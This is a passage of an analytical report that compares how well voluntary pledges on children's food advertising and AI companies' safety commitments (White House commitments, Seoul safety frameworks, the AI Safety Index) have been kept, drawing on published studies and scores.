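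Of the 37 studies that measured children's exposure, 15 pointed toward a benefit, 15 toward harm and 7 toward no difference. Only four of the results pointing toward a benefit and four of those pointing toward harm were statistically clear. Of the 18 studies of persuasive techniques, such as cartoon characters, 5 pointed toward a benefit and 12 toward harm. The reviewers rated the certainty of both sets of evidence as very low, partly because the results conflicted. They cautioned that their rating system favors randomized trials and may undervalue research of this kind.

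Laws did better than pledges in the count of study results. Ten studies compared a mandatory policy with no policy, and more of their results pointed toward a benefit than toward harm. Results pointed more often toward harm in the 29 studies that compared a voluntary measure with none, and that imbalance was statistically significant. Only four studies compared mandatory and voluntary rules directly. They also favored mandatory rules, but three of them were about Quebec.

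The contrast is much weaker when the studies are separated by design. The table does this for the 33 studies in the review that compared exposure with and without a policy.

| Policy and design | Toward benefit | No difference | Toward harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, before and after | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Voluntary, before and after | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Voluntary, signatories against others | 0 | 1 | 11 |
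| Voluntary, both comparisons | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Nearly all the unfavorable results for pledges came from comparing signatories with other companies. Some of these comparisons mainly measured who advertises to children. Landwehr and Hartmann's German study, for example, counted against the EU Pledge because signatories accounted for a larger share of child-targeted food advertising than non-signatories, which was probably also true before the pledge. In studies that compared advertising before and after a pledge or law took effect, pledges did almost as well as laws. But five of the six favorable results for pledges came from the United States, and three of the seven studies of laws examined the same British rules, so there are too few studies to rank the two approaches.

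Findings on self-regulation also varied with who did the research. Chambers, Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the volume, exposure and negative impacts of advertising for foods*, counted a study as favorable if at least half of its outcomes moved in the desired direction. By that standard, all seven studies conducted by the food industry were favorable, compared with seven of the 18 by academics, governments and advocacy groups. Six of the seven industry studies had judged products by the companies' own nutrition criteria. Among studies of laws, seven of nine were favorable.

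### Fewer food commercials on American television

The United States has the best long-run data. *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many food and restaurant commercials children saw between 2013 and 2022, using Nielsen ratings from an average of 41,000 households. It counts a program as a children's program if at least 35 percent of the audience was aged 2 to 11. The table gives the paper's figures for children aged 6 to 11. The figures for other programs are the total minus those for children's programs.

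| Commercials seen per child | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 4,860 | 1,046 | −78.5% |
| Children's programs | 1,745 | 52 | −97.0% |
| – CFBAI members | 1,293 | 27 | −97.9% |
| – Other companies | 452 | 25 | −94.5% |
| Other programs | 3,115 | 994 | −68.1% |
| – CFBAI members | 1,575 | 435 | −72.4% |
| – Other companies | 1,540 | 558 | −63.8% |

Food advertising on children's programs almost disappeared, and children saw far fewer food commercials overall. Preschoolers' exposure fell by about as much, from 4,611 commercials a year to 1,035. These are large improvements, though the pledges may not have caused them.

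The pledge probably caused only a small part of the fall after 2013. Commercials on children's programs from non-members, who had made no pledge, fell by 94.5 percent. If members' commercials had fallen at the same rate, each child would have seen about 71 of them in 2022 instead of 27. On this rough estimate, the pledge accounts for about 45 of the 1,266 member commercials per child that disappeared from children's programs. The estimate could be too low if non-members cut back to avoid criticism. It also excludes anything the pledge achieved in its first six years, before 2013.

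Children were also watching less television. Powell and colleagues cite surveys in which the time that children up to age 8 spent on traditional television fell by more than half between 2013 and 2020. If older children's viewing fell by half and nothing else changed, their exposure would have dropped from 4,860 commercials to 2,430. They actually saw fewer than half that many, so reduced viewing may not explain the whole decline. However, the surveys and the exposure figures do not cover exactly the same ages and years, and viewing may have fallen by more than the half assumed here.

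Children's programs accounted for 36 percent of the food commercials that 6- to 11-year-olds saw in 2013, but only 5 percent by 2022. This share partly determines the most a pledge can achieve, so even perfect compliance could now remove very few of the food commercials children still see. Lowering the audience threshold for children's programs to 20 percent would have raised the share to only 18 percent.

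Fast-food restaurants paid for 38 percent of the food commercials that these children saw in 2022, and most of those came from chains outside the initiative. Even after the decline, Black children aged 6 to 11 saw 72 percent more food commercials than white children in 2022, partly because they watched 62 percent more television. In 2013, the difference was 60 percent.

### Which products the commercials were for

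In the initiative's first years, the foods in the commercials hardly improved. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015) compared commercials from before and after it began, and members with other companies. According to Boyland and colleagues, Kunkel's team found no change in the share of food commercials around children's programs that advertised unhealthy products, but a significant fall in the share that used a licensed character to sell the least healthy foods.

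The advertised products improved after members adopted common nutrition criteria, which took effect in 2014. Powell and colleagues judged foods and drinks by the limits on fat, sugar and sodium that federal agencies had proposed in 2011. Of the members' food and drink commercials that 6- to 11-year-olds saw on children's programs, 94.6 percent were for products over these limits in 2013, compared with 51.0 percent in 2022. For non-members, the share fell from 89.8 to 79.3 percent. The drop of 44 percentage points for members, against about 10 for non-members, is stronger evidence that the pledge changed something than the fall in the number of commercials is.

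How much healthier the products became depends on the standard used to judge them. The federal proposal allowed 13 grams of added sugar in a standard serving, so a cereal that was nearly a third sugar could meet it. Such a cereal could also meet the companies' own per-serving limits.

Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, used a stricter test. CFBAI publishes a list of the products its members say they may advertise to children. The researchers compared the lists from 2017 and 2020, before and after the initiative tightened its criteria, and then checked which listed products companies advertised on children's channels in 2021.

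The lists had improved in several categories. Sugar in the typical yogurt fell from 9.3 to 6.0 grams per 100 grams, and in the typical sweet snack from 40.5 to 17.1 grams. Companies added plain water and milk to the lists. The typical cereal was still about 31 percent sugar. The new criteria may not have caused the improvements, because a federal rule requiring labels to show added sugar took effect in the same month.

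However, companies advertised only 86 of the 245 listed products on children's channels, and these were mostly the less healthy ones. The researchers scored foods from 0 to 100 with the model behind Britain's advertising rules, which prohibit advertising to children for foods that score 62 or less. The median score was 47 for the listed foods that companies advertised and 72 for the rest.

| Listed products | Share of listed foods or drinks | Share of members' food or drink commercials seen |
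|---|---|---|
| Yogurts | 53% | 2% |
| Cereals | 13% | 62% |
| Unsweetened waters | 60% | Under 0.1% |
| Drinks with low-calorie sweeteners | 16% | 77% |

Members ran almost no commercials on these channels for unlisted brands, so a compliance check would have found few violations. But companies choose which of the products that meet the criteria to spend money advertising, so a longer list of healthy products need not change what children see. None of the drinks that members advertised contained added sugar, which was an improvement.

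### More commercials in Canada

Canadian companies adopted common nutrition criteria and put them fully into effect by the end of 2015. Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues tested the criteria in *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry’s self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (2018) by comparing commercials on 27 Toronto television stations in May 2013 and May 2016. They randomly sampled a tenth of the programs in which children aged 2 to 11 made up at least 35 percent of the audience and recorded the food commercials in the first half hour of each.

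Between 2013 and 2016, food commercials rose from 1.6 to 2.6 per 30-minute program, and those from members of the Canadian initiative (CAI) rose from 0.8 to 1.4. The share of members' commercials that were for less healthy products, by the British standard, fell from 93.3 to 78.5 percent, while the share for non-members stayed at about 80 percent. But because members aired more commercials overall, their commercials for less healthy products still rose from about 0.7 to 1.1 per program.

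In 2016, Potvin Kent and colleagues also examined programs in which children made up 15 to 34.9 percent of the audience, where most members' promises did not apply. In these programs, 81.6 percent of members' commercials were for less healthy products, not significantly different from the 78.5 percent in programs the criteria covered. Members may have changed their advertising everywhere, or the criteria may have had little influence on it.

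The study shows that companies can adopt uniform nutrition criteria while advertising more food to children, because the criteria limit which products they advertise but not how often. It does not show that the pledge caused the increase. Television stations may have been airing more commercials of every kind, as the researchers acknowledged. They also counted commercials per program without measuring how many children watched each one, so children could have seen fewer commercials if audiences shrank.

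### The comparison of 22 countries

The most striking result against pledges comes from Kelly, Vandevijvere and colleagues (2019), in *Global benchmarking of children's exposure to television advertising of unhealthy foods*. They combined television recordings made in 22 countries between 2008 and 2017, and classified the food commercials by a WHO standard for which foods companies should be allowed to advertise to children. For twelve of the countries, they could also identify the five hours of the day when the most children were watching. During those hours, countries with an industry code averaged 3.8 unhealthy food commercials per channel per hour, compared with 2.6 in countries with no policy.

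The codes did not necessarily cause the extra advertising. Kelly and colleagues had data from only one point in time for nearly every country, so they could not tell whether advertising rose or fell after a code began. Suppose a pledge cut such commercials from six an hour to four in one country, while its neighbor had no pledge and 2.6 an hour all along. A researcher who recorded both countries afterwards would find more advertising in the country with the pledge, even though the pledge had worked.

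The dates weaken the causal interpretation further. The researchers counted Colombia among the countries with a code, but they recorded its television in 2012 and its code began in 2013. Malaysia's code began in the same year as its recordings. The countries also differed in other ways. Those with a code included Canada, Spain and New Zealand, while those without one were Costa Rica, Guatemala, Malta and Chile before its law. Large, rich advertising markets may attract both more commercials and more pressure for a pledge.

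Countries with codes had more unhealthy commercials than countries without a policy, even excluding Canada, an outlier at 13.4 an hour. The other five countries with codes ranged from 3.5 to 4.5, while the highest country without a policy had 3.0. A country can therefore have a code and still have heavy advertising at the times when most children are watching. Children's peak viewing often lasted until 10 p.m. or later, when few programs have an audience that is mostly children. The ten largest advertisers had all signed the worldwide pledge (IFBA), yet they accounted for 40 percent of the unhealthy food commercials across all hours and countries.

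### What laws achieved

Quebec has banned commercial advertising to children under 13 since 1980. Researchers have often compared French- and English-speaking children there, because English speakers can more easily watch channels from outside the province, where the ban does not apply. Chambers and colleagues report that French-speaking children saw a less harmful mix of food advertising, and that a study by Dhar and Baylis (2011) also supported the ban. But French-speaking children still saw many commercials for unhealthy food. Potvin Kent and colleagues explain that the law does not single out unhealthy food and lets companies advertise to teenagers and adults, whose programs children also watch.

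Chile's 2016 law banned television commercials for products high in sugar, salt, fat or energy during programs aimed at children and programs whose audience was at least 20 percent under 14. According to *Associations between exposure to advertising of foods high in fats*, children's minutes of exposure to such commercials fell by an average of 44 to 58 percent. This is one of the clearest reductions in the literature, but it comes from comparing the years before and after the law, so changes in viewing habits could explain part of it.

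The United Kingdom had less success. Between 2007 and 2009, it phased in a ban on commercials for food high in fat, salt or sugar on children's channels and during programs that particularly appealed to 4- to 15-year-olds. Its stated aim was to significantly reduce the exposure of children under 16. *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children* (Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2012) tested this by examining all the commercials available in one region of England during a week in October 2006 and a week in July 2009, more than a million in all. The study measured exposure in person-minutes, so two children who each watched a 30-second commercial counted as one person-minute.

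Companies followed the rules almost perfectly. Of the 68,545 person-minutes of advertising that children watched in the restricted slots, only 8 were for restricted foods, all from a single broadcast. But these foods' share of all the advertising children watched did not fall. It was 6.1 percent in 2006 and 7.0 percent in 2009. Adams and colleagues found no significant change in the odds that a minute of advertising was for an unhealthy food (odds ratio 1.05), though the viewing totals they published give a ratio of about 1.15.

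Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reached a more favorable conclusion. Its final review, as Boyland and colleagues recount, found that children's exposure to these commercials in and around children's programs had fallen by 52 percent. Ofcom and Adams and colleagues could both be right, because Ofcom mainly asked whether the rules worked in the programs they covered, while Adams and colleagues looked at everything children watched. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure* reports that some other British studies found a fall in total exposure, although food commercials became more common outside children's peak viewing hours. Adams and colleagues also compared only two weeks, one in autumn and one in summer, which is little evidence for judging a national policy.

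The British case matters for judging pledges because narrow coverage limited the rules' effect even though they were mandatory and companies obeyed them. Ireland's law had a similar limitation. After it took effect, children's networks such as Nickelodeon showed about one food commercial every two hours, while general channels, which many children also watch, showed one every 10 to 15 minutes.

Both laws reached some programs where children were a minority of the audience, so narrow coverage may not fully explain why Chile did better than Britain. The researchers also measured different things. The Chilean study counted minutes of exposure, which fall when children watch less television, while the main British result was a share of all advertising, which need not change when viewing falls.

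Other laws had mixed results. In South Korea, children saw fewer commercials for unhealthy food during the restricted hours. In Spain, such commercials became more frequent on children's channels after new public health laws. South Africa restricted unhealthy food advertising from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., which should have covered much of children's viewing time. But Kelly and colleagues recorded 3.1 unhealthy commercials an hour at peak times there in 2017, the same as the average across the twelve countries.

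### Where the advertising went

The evidence for displacement, in which companies move restricted advertising elsewhere, is strongest in Britain. Restricted foods rose from 5.7 to 8.7 percent of the advertising seen by viewers of all ages between the two weeks that Adams and colleagues studied. Ofcom also acknowledged that companies had responded to the rules by airing more of these commercials during adult programs. Companies changed their methods too. Children saw 84 percent fewer food commercials with licensed characters, but the use of celebrities more than doubled.

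Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that food commercials during children's programs on American television fell by 45 percent in the decade to 2016, while the rate in other programs rose, as it would if companies had moved their advertising. After 2013, however, the number of food commercials that children saw during other programs also fell, by about two-thirds. Those programs came to account for 95 percent of children's exposure because commercials disappeared even faster from children's programs, so their rising share is poor evidence that companies moved their advertising.

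Some displacement is desirable, such as when companies shift marketing that appeals to children toward healthier products. *Prevalence of Child-Directed Marketing on Breakfast Cereal Packages* found that after Chile's law, cereal companies put fewer child-directed characters on boxes of cereals high in sugar or other restricted nutrients, and more on boxes of other cereals.

Online advertising is harder to assess. American companies increased their spending on new-media marketing to young people by 50 percent between 2006 and 2009, while CFBAI was getting started. More recent studies from Canada and Mexico, cited by Powell and colleagues, estimated that children see between 1,560 and 2,461 food marketing messages a year on digital media. Two-thirds of popular YouTube videos by child influencers featured at least one food or drink brand. The digital estimates count different things from television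 ratings, but they suggest that a child could now see more food marketing online than on American television, where children see roughly 1,000 food commercials a year.

Advertisers would probably have moved online even without the pledges, because children were spending more time on digital devices. But the evidence suggests that the pledges did little to improve the marketing children saw there. None of the three studies of digital marketing in Boyland and colleagues' main comparison pointed toward a benefit. In one, food marketing on the websites of Canadian signatories was more likely to be for less healthy products than marketing on other companies' sites.

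### What families bought

Fewer researchers have looked at purchases, but their results are more consistent. Boyland and colleagues found four studies that compared purchases with and without a policy, and three clearly pointed toward a benefit. Two of the three were about voluntary measures. In the United States, households with children bought bubble gum less often after CFBAI began, and children saw fewer commercials for it. After Singapore introduced a voluntary code in 2015, families kept less unhealthy food at home. Children there also reported eating fewer potato chips, but the change was significant only among 13- to 16-year-olds, not 9- to 12-year-olds.

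The other favorable study examined the British rules. In households with children, quarterly spending per person fell by £6.20 on restricted foods and £2.70 on restricted drinks. This is hard to reconcile with Adams and colleagues' finding that relative exposure did not fall. Commercials during children's programs may influence children more than those they see at other times. Families may also have cut back because Britain was entering a recession when the rules took effect.

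Evidence from outside television suggests that broad restrictions can affect what people buy. After London's public transport network stopped carrying advertisements for unhealthy food, households bought 6.7 percent fewer calories from it, according to *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*. Kovic and colleagues (2018) compared national sales data and found that junk food sales per person fell significantly in countries with government rules but not in those with self-regulation. The rules may not explain this difference, because governments that restrict advertising may also do other things to improve diets.

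It is unknown whether any of these changes affected children's health. None of the 44 studies in Boyland and colleagues' review measured body weight, tooth decay or diet-related disease.

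## How AI developers have kept their commitments

Studies of AI pledges have no data comparable to the counts of food commercials, so they mostly measure whether companies did what they promised. They also rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Apple signed last, in July 2024.

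The White House text included no criteria for judging whether a company had kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage in the text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it met the criteria, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents available by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

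| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
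| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple scored lowest with 13. The average was 53 percent, although Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the published abstract.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership in the forum could itself earn a company up to two of the 30 points, which explains part of the gap, but at most 7 of the 33 percentage points. The commitments also suited the forum's members better, since some of the other signatories did not develop large models of their own.

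Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the difference reflects which companies signed first and is little evidence of how signing changed their behavior.

### From a promise to a score

The commitment on model weights illustrates how the researchers gave promises numerical scores. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so the companies promised measures including "a robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might leak or steal the weights.

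Wang and colleagues awarded the point if a company's documents showed that it ran an insider threat program for its models or AI services. Anthropic received it because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk program. IBM and Salesforce offer insider threat services to customers, but neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own models, so both scored zero. OpenAI and Google also scored zero because the researchers found no clear evidence of a program at either company.

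The other two indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity measures for the weights and a rule limiting access to employees who needed it. Anthropic had described its cybersecurity measures, but its access rules did not specifically mention weights, so it met two of the three indicators, or 67 percent. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 percent, Amazon and Google scored 33 percent, and the other eleven companies scored zero. The average was 17 percent.

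Palantir, a data-analysis company, was one of those eleven. As far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. They therefore gave it full marks by default in their detailed results, which raised the average from 17 to 23 percent and left ten companies at zero.

The same rule raised the score for marking AI-generated content. Most companies whose main models produced only text received full marks for promises about sound and images. Among the eight companies whose models produced sound or images, the average was 84 percent instead of 92.

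The researchers chose to examine each company's flagship model. For Microsoft they used Phi-4, a fairly small model that was probably not powerful enough to fall under the July 2023 version of the commitments. A company could therefore lose points over a model that its promise did not cover. The September 2023 version instead applied to models stronger than the company's own best, which smaller developers could reach more easily.

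### What the scores measure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights very well without disclosing how, partly to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

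Some points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies received one for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Cohere earned the point for outside red-teaming by taking part in a public testing event. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organizations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies had promised "robust" insider threat programs, but the criterion for that promise did not test whether a program was robust.

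Reviewers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same promise. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues recorded that the bounty did cover model issues and gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment. OpenAI may have changed the program in the meantime, or the reviewers may have read its terms differently.

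Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that the wording was very loose and that even a bounty that left out many model problems arguably kept the promise. Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied with programs that excluded jailbreaks, or ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

The commitments were more explicit about testing whether a model could copy itself, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run such tests. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming in every area the commitments listed.

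The scores describe a single date, so they cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. Only five reported safety evaluations for severe risks such as help with weapons, and they might have done those evaluations without the pledge.

Wang and colleagues suggested that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they had done about each part of it. Anthropic already had a web page listing its commitments alongside its actions, and several other signatories had published accounts of their progress. The researchers did not always accept these accounts. For instance, Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was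 not already public.

### Grading companies on safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers more than promises, with 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used evidence available by June 3, 2026, including company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey that five companies answered.

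Reviewers graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades. The table gives the overall results and the grades for two areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
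|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI scored 83 percent in one study and a C in the other because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that a company had taken each promised step, while the index's reviewers judged whether its practices were good enough. The reviewers credited OpenAI for working with a range of outside testers, for example, but criticized it for letting staff use a model widely before the outside tests were complete.

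The reviewers also said that companies' actions did not match their leaders' public statements, especially at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Much of their evidence concerned lobbying. They contrasted the public messages of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with the conduct of Google, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk supported California's SB 1047, but his company xAI stayed largely silent on policy. These are inconsistencies, but a company can oppose a safety bill without breaking any promise.

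Whistleblowing provides more direct evidence of whether companies follow their own policies. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

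### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute chose the panel, and a panel less worried about these risks might have graded more generously, especially on existential safety. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

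Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also depend on a company's relationship with the institute. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether it endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. A company could reject that position and still be open about its own models.

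Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can add the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine the models. The objection has some merit because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the weights. But Mistral could publish a safety framework without changing how it releases models, and has not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher.

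The institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and often could not tell poor transparency from poor practice. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem. Both studies put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google near the top, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because companies that publish a lot score higher in both.

Small changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ cutoff, and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the previous edition.

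### The safety framework deadline

Outsiders could check without a scoring system whether companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The table shows what the sixteen original signatories had done by then. It draws on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Framework by the Paris summit | Original signatories |
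|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published between the two summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Draft only | xAI |
| None | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Thirteen companies still had to publish a safety framework after the Seoul summit, and six of them published a finished one by the deadline, the Paris summit. Most of the six did so in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened, which suggests that the deadline affected at least the timing. This is some of the better evidence that an AI pledge changed what companies did, although it covers only the publication of a document. xAI said it would revise its draft within three months, but the final version took about six.

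Four more companies signed after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve that have published frameworks. The other eight include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

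The institute suggested that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety promises because they look to government rules and standards instead. This could explain why a Chinese company would not sign, but it is a weaker explanation for why one would sign and then not publish a framework. It also does not apply to five of the eight companies without a framework, which were not Chinese.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025 and found that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to keep some part of their commitments. Its announcement, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), named Meta, xAI and Mistral. Meta had published a framework on time, but the commitments also required each company to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and the steps it would take to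 stay below it (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*).

Companies can formally meet these requirements and still keep a lot of discretion. The index's reviewers found that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also criticized OpenAI for allowing its leadership to override its internal safety advisory group. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model.

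*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management standards. Most of the companies had not documented independent oversight, such as a board risk committee or an internal audit team responsible for AI safety. But published documents could not show whether a company followed its framework, and a company that promised less in public might have had better internal processes.

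Companies reported different amounts of progress. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The institute gave Meta the same status, but two years after the Seoul summit it listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

### Reports on new models

In the White House commitments, companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, but they set no deadline. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later. It said it considered the first release experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

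Google's reply depended on when a model counts as released, and OpenAI's on which models require a report. People outside the companies were already using both models, so users had the same reason to want a report on the risks regardless of how the companies defined these terms. But the promise was vague enough for each company to argue that it had not broken it.

Complaints continued in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to for its newest models, including for loss of control. If true, this would be more serious than publishing a summary of a model's abilities late, because loss of control is one of the main dangers that safety frameworks are supposed to address.

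Companies' published reports vary in detail. The index's reviewers rated Google DeepMind slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because its model cards were less detailed. Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave, along with tests of whether they follow it. The institute had found no such description by June 2026.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

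In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. It set up the Superalignment team to lead the work. The promise was unusually specific, but outsiders could not check it because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or how much it used for this research.

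The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never gave it the promised share.

OpenAI said that it was integrating the work into its other research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI could still claim to have kept its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the promise was to work on a problem, which other teams can also do. Nobody outside the company could confirm or refute that claim without knowing its total computing power and how much of it went to this research.

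### Whether specific promises did better

The White House scores show no simple link between how precisely a promise was worded and how well companies did on it. Twelve of the sixteen companies earned the point for the vague promise of "advancing AI safety research", while only Anthropic documented an insider threat program, a much more specific promise. But companies did badly on two other vague promises. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. The scores depended as much on the researchers' criteria as on the original wording, because the researchers had to decide how much action was enough.

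OpenAI has kept at least one promise that had a deadline. In October 2025, as part of an agreement with California's attorney general over its restructuring, the company promised to appoint, within a year, a director who would serve only on the board of its nonprofit parent. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, accepted that the appointment met the requirement but complained that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still also sat on the company's board.

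It probably helped that this promise, unlike the others, was part of an agreement with a state official, and that appointing one director is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a fifth of a company's computing power. A company can also write a safety framework without changing how it trains its models, which may explain why several companies published theirs on time.

Too few promises have had dates to show whether companies keep dated promises more often than vague ones, and critics are more likely to write about failures than successes. Dates do make failures easier to identify. Mistral had clearly missed the deadline for its framework once the Paris summit ended. Google never said when its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due, so there was no date after which the report was clearly late.

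## How pledges are revised over time

A company that no longer wants to do what it promised can break its pledge, which outsiders may notice, or rewrite the pledge and comply fully with the new text. A compliance rate that stays at 99 percent for ten years therefore means little unless the reader knows how the terms changed.

Pledges can ratchet, meaning they are revised step by step in one direction. Signatories may tighten a weak first code as critics find gaps, or loosen a strict one when it begins to burden them. The largest food pledges have mostly become stricter. AI developers have added a lot to their safety frameworks since 2023 but have weakened the most burdensome promise, the pause pledge.

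### Food companies tighten their terms

When the American initiative (CFBAI) began in 2006, each company wrote its own nutrition criteria. In July 2011 CFBAI announced uniform criteria for every member's cereals, yogurts and other products, and gave companies until the end of 2013 to meet them. Stricter limits followed in January 2020, in response to new federal dietary guidelines and a redesigned nutrition label, according to Jensen and colleagues. The 2020 criteria limit energy, saturated fat, sodium and added sugar per serving. They also require a certain amount of fruit, vegetables, dairy or whole grain, or added nutrients. In January 2023 CFBAI extended its pledge from children under 12 to children under 13, without changing the nutrition criteria.

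The EU Pledge also became stricter. It first applied to programs in which at least half the audience was under 12. Its members lowered this threshold to 35 percent in 2012, then replaced their individual nutrition criteria with common ones. In 2022, they lowered the threshold to 30 percent and raised the age limit to 13.

Members of the Canadian initiative (CAI) wrote uniform criteria in 2014. Potvin Kent and colleagues explain that the criteria set no limits for chocolate, candy or soft drinks because the companies had said they would not advertise these products to children. In the researchers' 2016 sample of programs with many child viewers, 31 of the 187 commercials aired by members were for candy or chocolate. Some companies may have expected fewer children in the audience, but criteria that leave out a product cannot restrict it if a company advertises it anyway.

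### Did the threat of regulation cause the changes?

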